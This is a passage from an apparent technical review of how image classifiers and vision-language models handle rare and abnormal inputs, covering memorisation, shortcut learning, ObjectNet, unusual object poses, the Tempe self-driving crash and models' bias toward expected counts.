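Merging also depends on weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) proved that rare classes do not merge at any finite ratio if this penalty is small enough, although the angles between classes stay uneven. The paper also points out that a network with merged classes cannot classify all its training pictures correctly. Complete merging is therefore unlikely in the many networks that fit their training data almost perfectly.

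*Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) showed that averaging the loss within each class and then across classes restores the even spacing. This holds for any class sizes, as long as every class has at least one picture. Listed classes with no pictures still end up with identical vectors.

These proofs cover only training pictures and assume that their features can be adjusted freely. Training on a single picture of a mobile crane can place the crane's vector perfectly, but a new picture of a crane may still produce features that point elsewhere. Hong and Ling acknowledge that this simplification ignores how features depend on the input, and they cite a study in which neural collapse did not occur on the test images of three standard datasets. Merging also does not explain failures on the overturned box truck, because that truck shares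 a label, and therefore a vector, with the 8,994 upright ones.

### Shortcuts

A network takes a shortcut when it relies on a spurious correlation, such as the one between tractors and fields. It can also use an upright pose as a shortcut to recognise trucks. Such a network does well on typical pictures but makes mistakes on abnormal ones.

Suppose a network recognises trucks by adding up two pieces of evidence, measured in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). The shape of the body contributes 2 and wheels resting on a road contribute 3. The total of 5 means a 99.3% probability that the object is a truck. When the truck lies on its side, the shape still contributes 2, but the wheels are no longer resting on the road, which contributes −3. The total falls to −1, a probability of about 27%, so the network rejects the truck.

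Training corrects this shortcut only to a limited extent. Suppose a network using only the shortcut gives the label "truck" a probability of 99% on each of the 1,000 ordinary trucks and 1% on each of the 10 overturned ones. The loss is then about 0.01 for each ordinary truck and about 4.6 for each overturned one. The overturned trucks account for more than 80% of the total, so fitting them would greatly reduce the loss. The network can do this by learning to recognise a truck's shape in any pose, but a large network can also memorise the ten pictures, and the average loss can be equally low either way. If the collection has no overturned trucks, the shortcut's errors on them add nothing to the training loss.

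A small set of pictures can also create shortcuts by chance. If there are 1,000 independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of all pictures, about 16 of them will appear in all six pictures of overturned box trucks by chance (1,000 × 0.5⁶). With 60 pictures, almost certainly none would appear in all of them. A network trained on the six might therefore associate overturned box trucks with yellow jackets or wet grass because all six pictures happen to include them.

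Becker and colleagues gave every training picture a second, random label and added an output layer trained to predict it from the network's features. Because the labels were random, the layer could predict them only if the features retained details of individual pictures. The researchers then penalised the network for retaining such details. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, accuracy on the training pictures stayed the same but accuracy on new pictures fell. The researchers suggest that the network had switched to features that the training pictures in a class shared only by accident. The result fits this explanation, but they did not identify the features.

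### Learning from a single picture

Textbooks usually treat memorisation as a fault, because a program that memorises its examples may have learned nothing general. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that it can be the only way to get rare cases right. His definition compares networks trained with and without a particular example:

memorisation = P(correct with the example in training) − P(correct without it)

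If networks trained with a particular photo of an overturned truck label it correctly 90% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 10% of the time, the photo's memorisation score is the difference, 0.8.

Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed in flight. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a dataset of n examples will include some of them exactly once. If such a subpopulation makes up about one in n of all inputs, memorising its only example is likely to help with later inputs of the same kind. If it is far rarer, memorising the example helps almost not at all. A learner can't tell from a single example which case applies, so to memorise the useful examples it has to memorise the useless ones as well, including some with wrong labels.

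He expresses the cost of not doing so as a lower bound on the error:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples that the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once in the training data. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and τ is about 0.47/n. If there are ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses the labels of these examples gets 90% of them wrong. This raises its error by about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points, above the lowest possible error of about 15%.

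The argument assumes that a learner can't work out the label of a rare subpopulation from the rest of the data, and that learning one member's label helps it label the others. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real pictures. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, giving each network a random 70% of the training pictures. This let them compare networks that had seen a given picture with those that had not, without the millions of training runs needed to leave out one picture at a time.

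About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number of pictures at random. The memorised pictures were therefore more useful than average, although some were mislabelled.

The researchers then looked for pairs in which a memorised training picture raised accuracy on a test picture of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

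| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test pictures in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test pictures that depend on only one training picture | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test pictures depended on a single training picture, as the theory predicts. Feldman and Zhang trained new networks on CIFAR-100 without the training pictures that these test pictures depended on, at most 1,015 of 50,000. Accuracy on the 888 affected test pictures fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy, from 76.1% to 73.5%.

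Some of these pairs reflect how the datasets were made. When a training picture raised accuracy on the other picture in its pair by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs. In more than 80% of the pairs the effect was smaller, and most of these pairs showed visually similar objects from different sets. Memorising an overturned truck seen from the side should therefore help with similar side views, but there is no reason to expect it to help with a view from above.

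Memorisation happens mostly in the earlier layers. Feldman and Zhang kept the features of a fully trained CIFAR-100 network, retrained only the last layer on the random subsets, and found 38 memorised pictures instead of 18,099. Retraining the last layer, as Terven and colleagues did, can change how strongly a network favours each class, but it probably can't add a representation of a rare case that the earlier layers lack.

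Newer experiments only partly support Feldman's theory. When Becker and colleagues suppressed memorisation in networks trained on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with uneven classes, the networks could no longer recognise the classes with few training pictures. On the full ImageNet, suppressing memorisation raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5%, but on a small part of it the benefit disappeared, so memorisation seems to matter most where examples are scarce. However, the penalty they used to suppress memorisation applied only to the last layer before the output, and memorisation increased in several earlier layers. When they penalised all layers, test accuracy did not improve. The gain on the full ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that a network can do without memorisation.

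Memorising rare examples may also help a network handle combinations it has never seen. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) proved that a simple linear model can learn rare features from one example each and then handle inputs that combine them. They also trained neural networks to add up three handwritten digits, and inserted symbols that each appeared only once in training. Networks that processed each image separately before combining the results gave correct answers even when a test example included two of these symbols. Networks did much worse if strong weight decay prevented memorisation, or if they processed the three images together.

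A photograph is more like the case where the images are processed together, because snow and darkness affect the same pixels. A network that has memorised one truck in snow and another at night therefore cannot process the two conditions separately when given a photograph of a truck on a snowy night.

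## Image classifiers tested on abnormal and rare images

Between 2016 and 2019, three teams tested image classifiers on new pictures of strange-looking objects, computer-drawn objects in odd poses, and household items photographed at random angles. The classifiers failed on most of these pictures. Models from 2025 and 2026 do much better on some of the same tests, though part of the gain may come from what their training data contains.

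### Strange cars, boats and sofas

In 2016, Saleh and colleagues tested five networks that other teams had trained on ImageNet, using two sets of new pictures limited to aeroplanes, boats, cars, chairs, motorbikes and sofas. The abnormal set was the group of about 600 web pictures from their 2013 study. The typical set had 8,570 ordinary-looking pictures, none from the training data.

The table gives error rates as percentages. Top-1 error is the share of pictures for which the network's first choice is wrong. Top-5 error is the share for which the right class is not among the network's five most probable choices.

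| Network | Top-1, ImageNet validation | Top-1, typical | Top-1, abnormal | Top-5, typical | Top-5, abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 38.1 | 49.5 | 75.0 | 24.0 | 47.1 |
| OverFeat | 35.1 | 45.4 | 75.6 | 22.3 | 46.7 |
| Caffe | 39.4 | 51.9 | 77.1 | 24.7 | 46.9 |
| VGG-16 | 30.9 | 44.0 | 77.8 | 26.3 | 47.5 |
| VGG-19 | 30.5 | 43.7 | 76.4 | 26.9 | 46.0 |

Between AlexNet (2012) and VGG-19 (2014), top-1 error fell by 5.8 percentage points on typical pictures and rose by 1.4 on abnormal ones. With about 600 pictures, chance alone can move an error rate of 75% by roughly 3.5 points in either direction, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Top-5 error did the opposite, rising by 2.8 points on typical pictures and falling by 1.1 on abnormal ones. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that the gap between typical and abnormal pictures was widening, but every network did far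 worse on the abnormal pictures by both measures.

The typical set controlled for dataset bias, which can lower accuracy even on ordinary pictures. VGG-19's top-1 error was 13 points higher on the new typical pictures than on ImageNet's validation pictures, and another 33 points higher on the abnormal ones. Saleh and colleagues concluded that dataset bias contributes to the failures but is not their main cause. The comparison with ImageNet is loose because the ImageNet figure covers 1,000 classes instead of six categories.

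The researchers report no human error rate on the same test, though they say people categorise such pictures correctly. The right category is also debatable for some pictures, such as a cross between a car and a boat. Online workers who labelled the set disagreed more about an object's category than about whether it looked abnormal. There appear to be no published scores for current models on this set, so it can't show how much of the gap remains.

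### Weighting pictures by how typical they look

Saleh and colleagues then tried to raise accuracy on abnormal pictures without training on the abnormal set. They retrained the last layer of AlexNet on 16,153 ImageNet pictures of the six categories, and multiplied each picture's loss by a weight τ that depended on how typical the picture looked:

total loss = τ(x₁) × loss(x₁) + τ(x₂) × loss(x₂) + …

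To score typicality, they used a one-class support vector machine, a program that learns the outline of a group from its members alone. Their most successful weight was

τ = α(T − μ)⁴ + β

where T is a picture's typicality score, μ is the average score, and α and β are constants. Pictures of average typicality get the smallest weight under this formula, while very typical and very atypical ones get the largest.

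| Weighting | Accuracy on abnormal pictures (%) | Accuracy on typical pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 83.5 |
| Random | 66.5 | 83.8 |
| More weight on typical pictures | 68.6 | 79.9 |
| More weight on atypical pictures | 70.6 | 84.1 |
| More weight on both extremes (fourth power) | 71.5 | 83.5 |

These accuracies are much higher than AlexNet's 25% in the first test, largely because the retrained network had only six possible categories. The fourth-power formula added 6.3 points on abnormal pictures without lowering accuracy on typical ones, which closed about a third of the gap between the two sets. When the network trained on 4,950 pictures from the PASCAL dataset instead, the same formula raised accuracy from 48.4% to 56.4% on abnormal pictures and from 64.2% to 72.4% on typical ones.

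It is not clear why the method works, since giving extra weight to either typical or atypical pictures helped. The researchers suggest that typicality scores give the network information about how the pictures of a class are distributed, which ordinary training leaves out. But weighting pictures by how memorable they are worked about as well as weighting them by typicality (68.3%). The researchers compared 13 schemes on the same test pictures, so the best scheme's score is probably a little too high, though all 13 did better than random weights.

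### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Pictures that people call weird differ from ordinary ones in many ways at once, but with a 3D model of an object, a researcher can change only the pose. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, bought 3D models of 30 objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, each belonging to an ImageNet class. They rendered 36 ordinary views of each. Google's Inception-v3 network correctly classified 83% of these views, compared with 77% of ImageNet's photographs, so the rendered images were realistic enough for the test.

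They then placed the objects at random angles and positions against a plain background. For the median object, the network correctly classified only 3.09% of the pictures. Tipping an object forwards or backwards by about 8 degrees from a correctly classified pose could be enough to cause an error.

The 3% figure is not an estimate of accuracy on the road, where buses are rarely upside down. It also reflects size as well as pose, because many of the random positions were far from the camera, and the network's correct answers tended to be for closer objects. But the network was far more accurate on ball-shaped objects, which look much the same from every side, so unfamiliar views probably caused many of the errors. Nearly all the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence also fooled two other networks trained on ImageNet, and about three quarters fooled YOLOv3, an object detector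 trained on a different dataset.

Alcorn and colleagues suspected that ImageNet lacks uncommon poses, and tested whether adding them would help. They retrained AlexNet with misclassified poses of the 30 objects. Its median error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%, so little of the improvement carried over to new objects. The researchers acknowledge that using many more 3D models per class might have produced a better result.

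In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and newer models the same test. They showed 51 objects upright and rotated, and offered two labels for each picture, one right and one wrong, so random guessing would score 50%.

| | Accuracy on upright objects (%) | Accuracy on rotated objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
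| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

The researchers chose almost half of the rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong, which made the test harder for networks than for people. On the rotated pictures that EfficientNet got right, the five vision networks averaged 80%, well below people's near-perfect score.

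One of those five networks had been trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures but scored only 70.1% on rotated objects, so a huge collection of photographs was not enough by itself. Gemini 1.5 Flash did almost as well as people, but the experiment does not show which part of its training or design explains its accuracy. People did about as badly as the vision networks when they saw a picture for only 40 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing, although they made different mistakes.

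More recent work has moved from recognising rotated objects to reasoning about rotation. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) found that vision-language models recognise the result of a 180-degree rotation when they see it, but often cannot predict it from the original picture. In *AdaLoop* (2026), which uses visual puzzles such as paper folding and jigsaws, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 92.6% on the standard puzzles and 80.6% on a set designed to differ from them. The models were tested without training on these puzzles, so the lower score may only mean that the second set is harder. Neither study measures how well current models name an overturned truck.

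### The Tempe crash

Alcorn and colleagues cite news coverage of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, as an example of machine learning failing on natural inputs unlike its training data. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave a more complicated explanation in its 2019 report.

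The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and was roughly 110 metres away, far enough to stop. The system first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and later between "bicycle" and "other". It never classified her as a pedestrian.

Gaps in the training data could explain the changing labels, since a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road is rare and combines features of two classes. But the Board traced the failure mainly to the system's design, which did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the system also discarded the object's earlier positions when predicting where it would go next. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary, so for most of the approach it did not predict that Herzberg would enter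 the car's lane. A system that had kept the earlier positions could have detected steady movement across the road without knowing what the object was.

Two further design choices delayed braking. The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car maker's emergency braking while the self-driving system was in control. The Board named the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

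More training pictures of people pushing bicycles at night might have kept the label steady at "pedestrian", and the system could then have predicted a path from Herzberg's speed. The pictures would not have removed the braking delay or made the operator look up. The crash shows how a rare case can lead to a fatal error when the rest of a system depends on a stable label, but it is weak evidence of how much harm missing training pictures cause by themselves.

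### Household objects at random angles

The 3D tests did not show whether networks would also fail on photographs of real objects. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to photograph things in their homes. A phone app randomly chose the room, how the object was turned and whether to photograph it from above, from the side or at 45 degrees. It also drew a box on the screen to show the right position. Workers never saw an example picture, since one might have led them to choose a standard-looking chair or kettle.

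The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 pictures, and the researchers kept 50,000, covering 313 classes. They removed many because the worker had photographed a screen instead of an object. The remaining pictures are easy in some ways, since the object is usually in the centre and rarely hidden.

Of the 313 classes, 113 also appear in ImageNet. On pictures of these 113, six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's pictures of the same classes. ResNet-152, a network from 2016, classified 29% of the pictures correctly. Seven people who named the objects were right about 95% of the time.

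Every picture came with a record of the object's rotation, the viewpoint and the room, so the researchers could check whether these conditions caused the errors. ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 20 points between its best and worst rotations, 15 between viewpoints and 15 between rooms. When the researchers kept only the conditions that suited the network, its accuracy returned to nearly the usual level. Random angles and rooms therefore explain most of the loss, although workers could not turn every object as instructed, and some objects, such as a full bucket, are harder to hold upside down than others.

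Training on a few ObjectNet pictures did not fix the problem. The researchers made one exception to their rule against training on the set and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on pictures from the shared classes. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class and to 50% with 64. On 11 other datasets, eight pictures per class had typically added about 37 points. The smaller gain on ObjectNet fits the earlier evidence that retraining the last layer cannot supply features that the earlier layers lack.

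ObjectNet scores have since risen greatly. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a Meta model trained on 5.4 billion web images with text. Without task-specific training, the model scores 88.2% on the 113 classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, higher than its 85.4% on ImageNet. Its score falls to 79.0% on all 313 ObjectNet classes, partly because it has more names to choose from.

The gap appears to have reversed only because some of ImageNet's labels are wrong. SigLIP 2, a similar model from Google, gets 88.0% on the shared ObjectNet classes and 85.0% on ImageNet. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) tested it on a version of ImageNet with cleaner labels, and its score rose to 92.9%. With the cleaner labels, ObjectNet is still about five points harder than ImageNet. The best models are about seven points below the human score from 2019.

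Both training data and model size seem to have helped narrow the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet scores. In *MoE-ViE*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models of different sizes on the same collection of web pictures. A small standard model scored 67.5% on ImageNet and 50.6% on ObjectNet, so web data had already reduced the gap to 17 points, from 40 to 45 in 2019. A larger one scored 79.7% and 74.9%, a gap of five points. The larger model also divides each picture into smaller patches, which may explain some of its advantage. Zhang and colleagues report that their largest model performs about as well overall as the Perception Encoder, which is 1.7 times its size.

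Training on video may help too. When Meta's researchers trained the Perception Encoder further on 22 million captioned videos, its accuracy rose by 1.1 points on ObjectNet and only 0.2 on ImageNet. In videos, objects often turn or the camera moves around them, which would supply views that photographers tend to avoid.

### Accuracy by class frequency

ObjectNet measures rare cases within mostly common classes. To study rare classes, researchers usually train a model on a long-tailed dataset and test it on one where every class counts equally. Common choices are ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* compares several recent methods on both, with networks either trained from scratch or initialized from CLIP. The table shows the method with the best tail accuracy in each setting, with the usual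 cutoffs for head, middle and tail classes.

| Dataset | Starting point | Head (%) | Middle (%) | Tail (%) | All classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | From scratch | 66.3 | 54.5 | 39.6 | 57.0 |
| ImageNet-LT | CLIP | 80.4 | 77.7 | 75.2 | 78.4 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | From scratch | 76.8 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 73.5 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | CLIP | 77.4 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 81.2 |

On ImageNet-LT, accuracy without CLIP is 27 points lower on rare classes than on common ones, even though the method already compensates for uneven classes. With CLIP, the gap is five points, but the two settings use different network designs, so CLIP's training data may not account for the whole improvement. On iNaturalist, the model that starts from CLIP is more accurate on rare species than on common ones. One likely reason is that methods of this kind are designed to favour rare classes. Some common species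 may also be hard to tell apart.

ImageNet-LT makes some classes rare by removing pictures of things that are often common online. A class with ten pictures in ImageNet-LT may have thousands in the web pictures that CLIP learned from. A CLIP-based model's score on ImageNet-LT therefore doesn't show how well the model would learn a class that is rare everywhere.

Wild species are a closer test of rarity. *Perception Encoder* reports zero-shot results on an earlier version of iNaturalist, which has some 2,100 narrowly defined classes. The paper's model, from Meta, classified 41.1% of the pictures correctly, compared with 31.5% for SigLIP 2 and 19.4% for an older model, InternVL-C. Rarity does not explain all the errors, because the task is hard partly because many species look alike. But the same Meta model scores 88% on common objects such as kettles and chairs at odd angles, which suggests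 that large web collections have improved recognition of familiar objects in unusual views more than recognition of rare ones.

### Have newer models closed the gaps?

Published scores strongly suggest that these failures are in the past. Accuracy on the shared ObjectNet classes has risen from 29% for ResNet-152 to 88%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people on rotated objects in 2024. The Perception Encoder loses five points on the ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt in 2019, compared with 11 to 14 points for older classifiers.

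These scores would be less impressive if the models had trained on the test pictures. Barbu and colleagues expected this problem because ImageNet had already turned out to share pictures with a well-known set of bird photographs. They released ObjectNet without a training set, banned training on it, and put a red border one pixel wide around every picture so that developers could search for copies in their own data. The border can't keep the pictures out of data collected from the web, so it helps only if developers search for it.

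Leaked test pictures are unlikely to explain the whole rise. A model trained on pictures with text gains most from a leaked picture when the text names the object. Meta's captioned videos also contributed to the rise without relying on ObjectNet pictures. Ollikka and colleagues made new pictures for their test, so Gemini had probably not trained on those exact images, although preview pictures of the same 3D models are online. Later models could have trained on the published test.

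Even without leaked copies, billions of web pictures probably include many chairs on their sides and kettles seen from above. In that case the improvement is real, but it comes from filling a gap in the training data and is weak evidence of how models handle inputs that are still missing. In Alcorn and colleagues' retraining experiment, the network learned odd poses of the objects it had seen but hardly any of other objects. However, that network was AlexNet, and current models may generalise much better. Fairly recent models still do poorly on some harder tests. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), two open chat models from 2024 scored 30% and 36% on counterintuitive pictures.

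If a model still scored near 88% on a new version of ObjectNet, photographed after the model's training data was collected, leaked test pictures could not explain its accuracy. Barbu and colleagues automated most of the collection so that others could repeat it. Workers spent about a minute and a half on each picture and earned around $10 an hour, so wages for all 95,824 pictures would have come to roughly $24,000.

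## Vision-language models and rare content

ObjectNet scores rose mostly because newer models learned from billions of web images paired with text. But these models are still much less accurate on things that seldom appear online, and they often misdescribe a common object when one of its details is unusual.

### Classifying pictures by name

A model such as CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a vector and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. Training on pictures and their online captions moves each picture's vector closer to the vector of its own caption and further from those of other captions in the batch. Nobody has to label the pictures or draw up a list of classes.

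To classify a picture, the user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a truck", and the text network turns each phrase into a vector. The model takes the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and each phrase's vector, multiplies it by a scaling factor, and converts the results into probabilities. If the cosine is 0.28 for "truck" and 0.25 for "shed", and the factor is 100, the scores are 28 and 25, which makes "truck" about 20 (e³) times as probable as "shed". If these are the only two classes, "truck" gets a probability of about 95%.

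In zero-shot classification, a user can add a class such as "mobile crane" by writing another phrase, without supplying any pictures.

### Accuracy and the number of examples

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how closely a model's performance on a concept follows the number of examples of that concept in its training data. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. The concepts were class names and nouns from the captions and prompts used to test image search and image generation. They counted how often each concept appeared in five training datasets, including CC-3M (about three million images) and LAION-400M (about 400 million).

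Web pictures have no class labels to count, so the researchers indexed the words in every caption and ran the pictures through RAM++, a program that tags the objects in an image. A picture counted towards a concept only if its caption contained the word and RAM++ found the object. Using both searches mattered because many captions named things the picture did not show, or left out things it did. The counts are still estimates, since RAM++ may miss rare objects.

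The researchers compared the counts with the results of 34 models, ten of them versions of CLIP and 24 of them image generators. For the CLIP models, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

This held for classification and image search across every network design and training collection tested. The image generators showed the same pattern in scores for the attractiveness of their pictures.

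In the formula, b is the gain in accuracy associated with a tenfold increase in examples. Suppose b is 10 percentage points and accuracy is 20% with 100 examples. Reaching 30% then takes 1,000 examples, 40% takes 10,000 and 50% takes 100,000, so a gain of 30 points requires 1,000 times the data. If the concept appears in one of every 100,000 web images, a collection would need ten billion images to include 100,000 examples.

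Models might score well on common concepts only because a large collection is more likely to contain near-copies of the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues took a collection of 200 million pictures, removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets, and examined models trained on the rest. This changed the models' scores a great deal, but accuracy still rose with the number of training examples of a concept. The same trend appeared when the training pictures and captions were entirely synthetic.

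The trend compares different concepts within one model. It does not directly show what would happen if a developer collected more pictures of a single concept, so the 1,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. Common concepts may also be easier for other reasons. For example, few things look like a dog, while a rare snake may look much like several other snakes. The researchers averaged results for concepts with similar counts, so individual concepts can fall far from the trend.

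Increasing a model's size can also raise accuracy without more training examples. The larger *MoE-ViE* model did far better on ObjectNet than a small one trained on the same images. But the Perception Encoder's low score on wild species suggests that models still do worse on rare concepts even when trained on billions of images.

### Neglected concepts

Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, found the same link between frequency and accuracy with a different method of counting. They ran a simple text search on the captions alone and included synonyms listed by ChatGPT, since a caption may call a sneaker a "running shoe" or a "trainer". Another language model, Llama 2, then discarded captions in which the word meant something else, such as captions about tiger sharks or the golfer Tiger Woods when the concept was the animal. The researchers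 checked samples by hand and adjusted the definitions they gave Llama 2 until more than 85% of the captions it kept were relevant.

CLIP reaches up to 80% average accuracy on ImageNet, but Parashar and colleagues found more than ten classes on which it scored below 10%. One was the night snake, among the rarest ImageNet classes in LAION's captions. The chat models GPT-4V and LLaVA failed to recognise a night snake, and the image generators DALL-E 3 and SD-XL failed to draw one. All four systems are now old, so these failures are not evidence about current ones.

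The developers of CLIP and of MetaCLIP, a similar model, had tried to prevent such imbalances by aiming for roughly equal numbers of pictures for each of about 500,000 search phrases. MetaCLIP's developers allowed at most 20,000 pictures per phrase, but the average was only about 1,200, and more than half of the phrases, including "gyromitra" (a fungus) and "poke bonnet" (an old-fashioned hat), had fewer than 50. Capping the number of common pictures doesn't add rare ones that the web lacks. Equal numbers per phrase also don't mean equal numbers per concept, because "sneaker" and "running shoes" were separate phrases for much the same thing, and pictures found with "keyboard" often showed a mouse and a computer as well.

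A model can also get a low zero-shot score because the test uses a less common name for an object. "ATM" appears about ten times as often in LAION's captions as "cash machine", the name that ImageNet tests normally use. When Parashar and colleagues replaced each class name with its most frequent synonym, accuracy rose without further training, because the model had already learned some of the objects under another name. The developer of the truck detector could try "crane truck" in place of "mobile crane" before paying for new photographs.

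### Familiar subjects with one detail changed

Both studies count how often a thing appears without recording its condition, so they can't show how well a model handles rare cases within a common class.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on an extreme form of rare content. They changed one countable detail in each of a set of well-known subjects and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" For the animals, they used an image generator to add a leg to 23 birds and 68 mammals, then checked by hand that the extra leg was clear.

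All five models scored 100% on the unaltered pictures, both when naming the subject and when answering the question about it. They averaged 17.05% on the altered pictures.

| Topic | What the researchers changed | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Added a leg | 2.1 |
| Logos | Altered a feature, such as the number of stripes | 6.1 |
| National flags | Added or removed a star or stripe | 9.3 |
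| Chess pieces | Removed or replaced a piece in the starting position | 26.3 |
| Game boards | Added or removed a row or column | 2.3 |
| Optical illusions | Reversed the correct answer in half of the pictures | 50.9 |
| Patterned grids | Broke the pattern in one cell | 22.4 |

The illusions raise the average because the models only had to answer yes or no, and half of the illusions were in their original form. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4%.

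These models could identify a five-legged dog as a dog, so their failure differs from that of classifiers on ObjectNet, which misnamed objects. Missing the unusual detail matters when that detail is what the user wants to know. For example, a firm that inspects damaged vehicles may already know that a picture shows a truck and want to know whether a wheel is missing.

### Learned expectation or poor counting?

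A model may give the wrong number of legs for a five-legged dog because it counts badly. It may also have learned to expect four legs on a dog, and so answer four without using the legs in the picture. Bad counting alone should spread the wrong answers over several numbers, such as three, four and six. But in Vo and colleagues' test, 75.7% of all answers matched the usual fact.

This share suggests that models answer from expectation but does not prove it, because most of the changes were small. A model that overlooks one leg of a five-legged dog also answers "four". Missing parts provide a better test, because a model that overlooks legs on a four-legged spider would report fewer than four, not eight. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used 554 generated pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of one part, such as a spider with four legs or a car with six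 wheels. When parts were missing, 64 to 67% of the answers gave the usual number, compared with 22 to 36% when there were extra parts. Overlooking parts can't explain this result, which also suggests that a model is more likely to misreport a truck with a missing wheel than one with an extra wheel.

Across 16 models, accuracy averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the altered pictures were not much harder to read. In about 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number.

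Accuracy was 82% on altered buildings but only 20% on spiders, insects and other crawling creatures. The expectation of a particular count is probably stronger for spiders, because almost all of them have eight legs, while cottages vary in how many chimneys they have. Crawling creatures also tend to have more parts to count, which would lower accuracy even without such an expectation.

Vo and colleagues tried to weaken the expectation by removing the background. For the animals and logos, they cut out the object without changing the number of legs or stripes. Across all seven topics, accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of answers matching the usual fact fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. The models could therefore count many of these details, and the background had helped to trigger the usual answer. However, more than 60% of the answers were still wrong, so poor counting or a remaining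 expectation also causes many of the errors.

Alam (2026) points out in *Beyond Perception Errors* that a plain background may also make the legs easier to see. Alam therefore turned the pictures upside down, which keeps all the detail but makes the subject look less familiar, and tested 14 models on four of Vo and colleagues' topics: animals, logos, flags and game boards. Flipping the pictures raised average accuracy only from 11.6% to 13.3%. When Alam also reworded the question to avoid words such as "animal", accuracy reached 20.7%, and on the animals alone it rose from 3.6% to 22.2%. The new question asked for the "visible" legs, which may have helped on its own. Even so, all 14 models improved and gave the usual answer less often, which again supports the view that expectation is part of the cause.

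In another experiment, Alam showed the models ordinary pictures of finished board games, such as noughts and crosses, and asked them to name the winner or loser. They were right 67.1% of the time under the normal rules and 52.5% when the rules were reversed, so that three in a row lost the game. Guessing would give 50%. When Alam replaced "winner" and "loser" with made-up words, the difference shrank from 14.6 points to 2.3. The boards were the same throughout, so the difference came from the familiar meaning of winning and losing.

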